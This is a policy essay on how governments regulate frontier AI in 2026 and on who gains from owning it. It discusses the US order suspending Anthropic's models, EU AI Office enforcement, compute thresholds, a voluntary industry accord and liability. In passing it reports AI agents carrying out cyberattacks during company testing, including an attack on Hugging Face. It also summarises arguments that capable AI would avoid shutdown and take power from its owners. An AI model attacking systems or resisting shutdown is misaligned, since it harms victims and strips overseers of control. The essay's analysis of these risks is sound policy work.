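The US government has already stopped a frontier model, and did so quickly. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to its new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees. Anthropic cut off all users to be sure of complying. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned the department that users could bypass the models' safeguards.

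Two weeks later the department let about 100 American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. In return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

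Washington did this without a new law or years of hearings. The episode supports Trump's claim that the government already has great power over these companies, and it is strong evidence that officials are not always too slow.

It was still poor oversight. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before the order, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among cabinet members, advisers and business leaders. Anthropic got its models back by making promises rather than by passing a test that another company could prepare for. Altman said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

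The order was powerful but made little use of what the government's own experts knew. A better-funded CAISI would not have changed that unless somebody had to listen to it.

### Europe's first months of enforcement

The EU has nearly the opposite problem, because its AI Office has formal powers and a set procedure for using them but few staff. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations of a model with access to the source code, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) calculated in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce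 large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect their systems against theft.

The office had 145 staff in July, 38 of them in its AI safety team. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI estimated that only about 35 people worked on enforcement (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. A report by Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Rigid EU pay scales slow hiring, according to *EU blir världens AI-polis*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS.

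Touzet advised concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models. If there are seven such companies, 35 people would allow five for each. Five officials can read a company's reports and ask awkward questions, but they can't follow its research day to day. After a single incident, METR's investigators had to hand much of their reading to AI agents.

Even so, the office used its powers within a month, sending its first binding requests for information in late August. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and it sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law firm article on Mondaq. In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks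 their models had carried out during tests that summer. It plans to open formal investigations of both companies in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. By 5 December it had sent only requests for information.

Those investigations would be difficult cases under the AI Act, because it exempts some research and the attacks happened before release, during the companies' own testing. If the Commission can't treat a badly supervised test as a failure of risk assessment, its powers will not cover the kind of incident that has caused the most alarm.

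Politics may restrain Brussels more than its staffing does. In July, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The complaint about slowness is correct for the rules on high-risk uses of AI, which the EU has postponed from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). National governments, which must enforce many of those rules, are also late. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission of a contact point that was due the previous August (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

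### Foreign developers and open models

The EU can fine a developer based anywhere or cut off its access to European customers, according to an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the August requests also went to Chinese companies, and that an open licence doesn't exempt a model that could cause large-scale harm.

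European regulation works on a company that wants European customers, but not on a developer willing to lose them. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, so rules for the most capable ones must apply before then, and in the developer's own country.

Most of those developers are in China, which does have rules. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services. Chinese companies came close to the American frontier under this system, which suggests that requiring approval before release need not cripple an industry.

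The comparison has limits. China's assessments concentrate on whether a chatbot produces content the state forbids, political or otherwise, which is much easier to check than whether an agent would evade its developer's control. The rules also don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

### How California's definition aged

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar and takes effect in January 2027. Officials have little to do under these laws, because the companies write the documents and the state mainly checks that they exist and are truthful. The penalties are small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million per violation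 in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer, which suggests that several of the world's most capable models may fall outside a definition legislators wrote the year before. This is the best evidence I can think of for the claim that technology changes faster than law.

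Legislatures can easily change a compute threshold that goes out of date, and they can plan for this in advance. California's SB 53 already requires a state department to recommend new definitions every year. A legislature can also choose a lower threshold, as the EU has. It presumes that a model poses large-scale risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure.

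### The White House agreement

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the one-page voluntary accord of 29 September 2026, which Trump called "morally binding". They promised internal controls, including some to ensure that models don't hack other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor both report to a committee of the company's own board. The companies already did some of this or had promised it before, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

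NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord has no penalties or means of enforcement and doesn't settle who picks the auditors or what standard they apply. The last two omissions matter most. If companies pick their own auditors, Sinha's objection to company-invited evaluators applies here too, and without a common standard, two auditors could pass very different levels of risk. Days earlier, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objected that all safety claims about AI systems still rest on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose.

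*Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than each company grading only its own. Trump said that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole enterprise. Two months later, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

The text says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, it would have to answer the questions the accord leaves unanswered, and it would need an agency able to tell a good audit from a bad one.

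### Borrowing from aviation and banking

Amodei has proposed such a law twice. In June 2026 he called for qualified third parties to test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can refuse to certify an aircraft.

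Anthropic's accompanying framework would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. A system would rate evaluators and assign them, to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. The agency would review the thresholds at least once a year.

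On 30 November he went further, with five principles for a law.

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Outside evaluators work inside every frontier company with roughly an employee's access, as bank examiners do in large banks.
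4. A much more capable model has to wait 60 to 90 days before its developer can use it to build the next one, and an agency can extend the wait.
5. An agency sets levels of capability that no company may pass without matching improvements in safety.

Internal use is the most important addition, since OpenAI had not released the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But Amodei gave no values for the capability levels. He suggested that CAISSI set them, which has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent head.

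Aviation and banking show that an overseer can know less than the industry and still be useful, but they also show how such oversight can fail. The FAA had long let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying its aircraft, because Boeing had more engineers who understood them. Boeing played down a new flight-control system on the 737 MAX, the FAA did not grasp how dangerous it was, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Flying is still very safe, and few people saw the crashes as a reason to stop certifying aircraft.

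Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 for another reason. Its examiners had noticed many of its weaknesses, but supervisors had not made it fix them in time. The Federal Reserve's own review counted 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the number at similar banks. Evaluators embedded at an AI company could also know about a danger that nobody has the nerve to act on.

Regulatory capture is a fair worry about these proposals, since Amodei's company would help to shape rules for itself and its rivals. The size thresholds partly address this worry. The industries Stigler described used regulation to keep newcomers out, but a start-up would have no obligations under this framework until it was spending or earning on a very large scale. A better reason for suspicion is the difference between what Anthropic publishes and what it lobbies for. According to Diario TI, Charlie Bullock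 of the Institute for Law and AI said that Anthropic's lobbying aims at minimal oversight, and a draft Anthropic bill that came to light in October would have overridden state laws. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should leave states free to demand more.

Declining to write rules doesn't prevent capture either. In August the heads of three companies stopped a plan for an industry regulator by calling the president, and in June other companies' warnings reportedly helped get Anthropic's models blocked. This kind of influence is harder to see than lobbying over a published rule, and nobody can appeal against it, whereas a company that the EU fines can appeal to the Court of Justice.

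Regulators also need oversight. Trump has put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force that also includes the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that this treats model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. An agency that can block any model could also favour a president's friends or demand a model that flatters him. The usual protections are courts, published reasons and a legislature that reads the reports. CAISI has been silent since June, which removes one of these protections.

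In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, and they want to avoid creating any regulator that is likely to be misused, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. They still recommend spending more on the government's ability to understand automated AI research, because that knowledge would be useful whether or not the worst risks turn out to be real.

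### Whether giving up regulation buys security

Many politicians who oppose AI rules argue that the rules would make America lose its lead over China, not that governments are incapable of overseeing AI. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that without the ban America would lose the AI arms race. The Senate dropped the measure.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts for the sake of argument that national security is what matters, then asks whether deregulation achieves it. He thinks the case for deregulation rests on three false assumptions.

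The first is that speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri notes that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that fast, a country that gives up safety rules to gain a few months loses the rules for longer than it keeps the lead. This is probably his best point, and it is consistent with Amodei's estimate that the American lead is six to twelve months at most. The point would fail if recursive self-improvement made small leads grow.

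The second assumption is that rules slow innovation. Abiri answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards created Tesla and BYD instead of killing the car industry. The research he cites on environmental rules supports a weaker claim. A 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that the rules' effects on competitiveness are generally small and that they can encourage cleaner technology. Subsidies also did a lot for electric cars. Some proposals for AI are meant to slow it down, and the delay varies widely from rule to rule. Lifland expects Amodei's waiting period to cause a two-month delay, which is between a sixth and a third of America's lead. Publishing a risk report takes a tiny fraction of that time.

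Abiri also rejects the third claim, that a country without rules is safer. He argues that it would be more exposed to cyberattacks and machine-made propaganda in the near term, then to biological weapons as models make them easier to build, and eventually to systems nobody can control. When one country rushes, it also gives the others a reason to drop their own rules.

Abiri's first and third arguments conflict slightly. If capabilities spread across borders within months, American rules alone won't keep dangerous ones from hostile actors, since a foreign developer can publish them. The rules can still reduce theft, accidents and misuse in the United States, where the agents of 2026 did much of their damage. For biological weapons, his argument also depends on other countries keeping their rules.

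He also assumes that governments can write good rules and enforce them. If they could not do so at all, deregulation might be a bad choice and effective regulation might still be impossible.

### Three responses to a weak regulator

The record of 2026 shows that governments can oversee frontier AI to some extent. Britain finds flaws, the United States has blocked a model and the EU can demand answers from companies abroad. But no government yet combines the knowledge, legal power and independence to oversee it well. Some of the obstacles are decisions that a legislature could reverse in a year, while others would remain under any government, including the pay gap, the copies of open models already in circulation and a science that is still immature.

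An official who expects to stay weak might choose rules that need less expertise, such as liability, which lets victims sue after the harm and leaves the company to work out how to prevent it. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works better when companies know more about the risks than regulators do. The capacity premise is that they do. He also argued that liability works badly when the harm could exceed what the company can pay, or when victims can't show who caused it.

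Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is $1 billion. Liability therefore gives it no reason to spend $5 billion to remove the risk. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap if any insurer would sell that much cover. Liability would do nothing to deter a company from risking a disaster that left no courts to enforce it.

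Lawsuits therefore suit the ordinary harms of AI, such as a hacked company or a faulty diagnosis, but governments need some way to prevent the largest harms before they happen. After lawsuits, duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers require the least government expertise. Powers to block a model or a training run require the most, yet Washington has already used these powers with the least expertise.

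Having no rules is the hardest response to justify by pointing to governments' limited expertise, since a government that can't judge a safety report is no better able to judge a company's assurance that it doesn't need to write one. More expertise would also be cheap by the industry's standards. One per cent of the research budget of a company just large enough to fall under Anthropic's framework would equal CAISI's entire annual appropriation.

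## What owning AI would secure, and for whom

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, acting as a regulator rather than an owner. A state's power over AI companies comes mostly from law, and an investor's rights depend on courts that enforce them. Owners of advanced AI may still fare better than everyone else, as the ownership premise claims, but how much better depends on what they own.

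### Title, profits, control and direction

The powers involved in owning AI often belong to different people. A company can have legal title to a model and the chips that run it, and an investor can have a claim on the profits. Somebody decides what people may use the model for, and somebody has to be able to make the model do what they want.

Anthropic owns its Claude models but rents much of its hardware. It agreed to pay SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with Claude, $1.25 billion a month for computing power, as reported in Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*.

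Owning its models gave Anthropic some say over how the military used them, but only because a court upheld the law against the government. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) recounts that Anthropic refused to sign a contract unless the Pentagon promised not to use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain threat, which would have forced major companies to stop doing business with it. In August a federal court ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

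When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, it separated shareholders' rights to profits from their voting rights. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described its five classes of share. The figures below are approximate and also draw on Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

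| Holder | Share of the company's value | Votes on general matters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders | 9% | 50.1% through one special share, 11% through ordinary shares |
| Amazon | 14.7% | Almost none |
| Alphabet | 13.7% | Almost none |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5% | Almost none |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | None, but it elects most of the board |
| Everyone else | 58% | 39% |

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. The founders and the trust can choose who runs the company, but their votes don't ensure that its engineers can direct the models. OpenAI had full authority over the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it learned of the attack late.

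### Why countries want to lead

The military argument for leading is that a hostile country with better AI could win wars. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that Chinese developers would run alignment risks that American companies avoid. He thought that even if they escaped those risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. Bauschard agrees that America needs competitive weapons and defences, and that a country slow to build and adopt AI could lose productivity, customers and skilled workers.

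A country may also want its own AI so that nobody else can switch it off. The June order gave foreign governments good reason to worry about this, because it targeted foreign nationals.

The *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the British government adopted in January 2025, urged the country to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". It proposed a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity by 2030 and support for national champions. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind already counts as one. The company started in London, and its founders sold it to Google in 2014. Britain has many of the company's jobs and can regulate what it does there, but its American parent decides what it builds. Britain also has some influence over models it doesn't own, since its AI Security Institute has found flaws that American developers reported.

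The EU plans to build seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe needs at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (November 2026). For comparison, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and a private share sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The gigafactories could reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies, but not on the American companies that design the best chips.

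A government can get some independence more cheaply by running an open-weight model on its own computers, because nobody can withdraw that copy. The model would be some months behind the frontier, and the government would depend on the model's developer for a better one, but that might be acceptable for a tax office or hospital.

### Whether the winner could dominate everyone else

The military argument is much stronger if the winner of the race could take control of its rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other areas large enough for complete world domination. It corresponds to the highest values of the winner's advantage in models of AI races.

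Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubted that the first country to build AGI would gain such an advantage. If AI capability were measured in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader therefore needs a wide gap, which its rivals can work to close. They can copy the leader's models or steal them, since security at AI companies generally rates two or three on a five-level scale, and only level five withstands the most capable states. Katzke and Futerman warned that rivals could also attack the leader's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited Ding and Dafoe, who inferred from earlier general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. An army would still need large numbers of drones and other weapons, which have to be manufactured.

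Recursive self-improvement is still the best reason to expect a decisive advantage. If AI made progress ten times faster, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at today's pace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that progress this fast also makes loss of control more likely, and that no country would have the advantage if control were lost. That is a reason to fear winning, but a country that kept control might still dominate the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that none of their points is conclusive.

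They illustrate their argument with invented payoffs. At first, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does, so racing is better whatever the rival does. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because it is dangerous, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because domination is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with the new figures, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A government that believed these figures and was unsure what its rival would do would still race. The case for restraint therefore depends on their further claims that restraint makes the rival less likely to race and that cooperation has benefits of its own.

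Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that AI development is not a race because it has no finish line. The first country to build a powerful system would stay ahead permanently only if it conquered its rival, crippled its research or threatened it into submission. Otherwise the rival would learn from the leader. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors knew from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

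Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories, capital and skills that are hard to write down. AI depends on those chipmaking machines, so a country that controls the chips could keep a lead longer than one that relies on secret algorithms. They think an American lead in AI is worth having, but only as much as a lead in any other competitive industry.

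A very large lead could also endanger the country that has it. Bauschard cites FP Analytics' warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt their work before the advantage became permanent.

### Inventing AI and using it

Countries have often gained more from using a technology widely than from inventing it. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn studied how 15 technologies spread through 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person.

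Jeffrey Ding argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that this also applies to competition between leading states. Germany made many of the great chemical discoveries of the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding credits America's training of many ordinary engineers, who spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries. AI could follow the same pattern. Bauschard imagines America with the best model for mathematics while China has AI working in more factories, vehicles and hospitals.

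AI might spread differently from machine tools, however. Firms might need to reorganise less to use a system that can do a whole job than they did to use electric motors, which would let late adopters catch up quickly if they could buy it. But the owner of a system that can do almost any job might refuse to sell it and go into every business itself. Being first would then matter much more than it did for earlier technologies.

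### What investors bought in 2026

Few of the companies at the frontier offer ordinary investors much control. SpaceX listed in June, with Musk still in control. Anthropic, which listed later, was the first public company founded mainly to build frontier models. OpenAI remains private and doesn't plan to list before 2027. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that OpenAI's charitable foundation holds 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft 27 per cent, but only the foundation appoints the board.

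Share prices do not reflect the certainty of the slogan "whoever wins AI, wins". WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) reports that by the time Anthropic listed, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11 per cent since early October. Nvidia's shares fell for five days in a row even though its earnings beat expectations. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz wrote in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that estimates of Anthropic's value had ranged from $1.1 trillion to $2 trillion within a few months.

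Anthropic sold its shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $97.17, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*. The next day they closed at $88.91. By then, someone who bought at the opening price had lost a fifth of their money, while someone able to buy at the $83 offer price was up 7 per cent.

These movements cover too short a period to show whether AI companies will prosper, but they do show that investors can agree that AI is important and still disagree about what a developer is worth. One reason is cost. OpenAI reportedly expects to spend nearly $280 billion more than it takes in from 2026 to 2030, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. Another is competition, because many customers can easily switch models and rivals copy each improvement. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American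 Economy* (2004) that innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations, while consumers got most of the rest. If AI follows that pattern, most of the benefit will go to consumers, whether or not they own shares.

Some investors are also exposed to the same risk in several ways. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with equipment, has offered to finance its payments, and bought about $1 billion of its shares. If demand for Claude fell, Broadcom could lose sales, loans and the value of its Anthropic shares at the same time.

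### Who "we" are

When a politician says that "we" should own AI, the owner would usually be the government or a company based in the country. Citizens may benefit from the company as customers, employees or taxpayers, but only shareholders own any of it, and the richest 10% of American households hold nearly 90% of the shares that households own.

The best personal reason to buy AI shares is that they might work as insurance, rising in value if AI lowers wages. But the people most likely to need this insurance are often the least able to afford it. At a return of 4 per cent a year, someone needs $1.5 million to replace a salary of $60,000. Even if AI shares rose tenfold, that person would need $150,000 of them today.

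Altman argued in June 2026 that AI should be broadly distributed, not controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Cheap access to ChatGPT distributes the use of AI, but not the profits from it or control over it. Several proposals would go further.

A public wealth fund would hold shares for all citizens. Altman proposed one in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Under his plan, large American companies would hand over 2.5 per cent of their market value each year in shares, landowners would pay a similar tax in cash, and every adult citizen would receive a payment. Anthropic's annual contribution at its offer price would be $37.5 billion, or $150 for each of 250 million adults. Some public money is already invested in AI through GIC, which manages Singapore's reserves and has reportedly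 put at least $4.5 billion into Anthropic.

The main objection to such a fund is a conflict of interest. A government that paid its citizens out of AI profits would be reluctant to approve a safety rule that reduced those profits. Norway's oil fund limits a similar problem by investing only abroad, but an American fund that did the same could not own American AI companies. The payments would also leave out people in other countries who lose their jobs to the same models. A government that only wants the money can tax profits instead, since a 21 per cent tax gives it much the same income as a 21 per cent non-voting stake.

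Charitable ownership doesn't guarantee that the public will benefit soon. The OpenAI Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants that year, or about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. The foundation can't easily sell shares in a private company, so small grants now don't rule out far larger ones later.

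Supporters of public AI want governments or universities to build models that anyone can use and inspect. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released one, Apertus, in September 2025 and documented its training data and methods. Schools and courts can use such a model without the risk that a private owner will change its terms. But Apertus was well behind the frontier, and keeping up would cost tens of billions of dollars. A government that spent that much would also add another competitor to the race.

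Nationalisation would give the state ownership of the leading developers. Ackerman (2026) called for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and that "oligarchs" can't be trusted with it. Nationalisation would end the race between American companies if one agency ran them all. But the US constitution requires fair compensation, and Anthropic alone would cost about a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year. The engineers could also resign.

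The more serious objection, made by the magazine *Reason*, is that government control of AI would endanger civil liberties. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to help with mass surveillance, which it could not have done if it had been nationalised. Citizens would own the company in name, but whoever controlled the executive branch would decide how to use it.

### Owning a system that nobody can control

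In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that companies and countries racing to AGI mistakenly assume that intelligence is power and that they will hold it. Developers train an AI system instead of designing its behaviour piece by piece, and Aguirre says they don't know how to make a highly capable one either fully obedient or reliably concerned for people. Such a system would have reasons to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. He concludes that the system would take power from its owners, or that they would gradually cede power to it because it was faster and more capable.

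An owner in that position is like the owner of an escaped tiger, who still has legal title to the animal and is liable for what it does. Aguirre's objection concerns systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, and he wants people to build powerful tools that lack that combination. Owning such tools could be as useful as owning any other machine.

He goes too far in calling superhuman AI inherently uncontrollable. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) treats it as an open research question whether a system able to resist correction can be made to accept it. But the ownership premise requires confidence that it can, and nobody has good grounds for that confidence yet.

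People can also lose control of AI without it rebelling. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no other way to run essential services. Its leaders may also hand over control deliberately. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned against a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi wrote that most AI companies know people don't want a handover but have no better plan for superintelligence.

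Defenders of racing reply that the leader is best placed to solve the problem because it has the most capable models to study, and those models can do some of the research. A careful leader can also use its lead to wait. On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems would stay under human control, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

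The reply is persuasive about access to advanced models, but less so about speed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Much safety research also measures danger, which helps only if the developer can stop when the results are bad. A leader may be able to make AI controllable if it is free to stop, but it loses much of that advantage if it has to keep racing. It would lose less by stopping if its domestic rivals had to follow the same rules.

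### Ownership under regulation

The drug industry shows that private ownership can flourish under strict rules. Since 1962, companies have had to show the US Food and Drug Administration that a new drug works, as well as that it is safe, before selling it. Investors still own the companies, and patents protect their drugs from copies for years. When Anthropic listed, the drugmaker Eli Lilly was only just behind it among the world's most valuable companies. Approval probably makes Lilly's drugs more valuable, because doctors don't have to rely on the company's own claims about what the drugs do.

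The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that requiring proof of effectiveness had more than halved the number of new drugs, though other researchers blamed part of the fall on other causes. Similar tests for AI could delay useful products, and legislators would have to weigh the delay against the harm the tests prevent. Arbel and Tokson point out that every advanced economy makes this trade-off for drugs and cars without giving up on leading those industries. Some opponents of a ban on superintelligence also support testing. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* rejects fears of extinction but calls for government standards and for independent experts to test and approve the more powerful systems.

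Foreign drug companies must pass the same tests as American ones to sell in America, so the tests don't put American companies at a disadvantage there. Similar rules for AI would not bind a Chinese military project, so a country that fears one also needs chip controls, defences or a treaty. That is a reason to choose domestic rules carefully, but investors have a reason to want some, because an accident at one company can hurt the others. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, owners of other American plants faced stricter rules and a more hostile public, although their own reactors had not failed.
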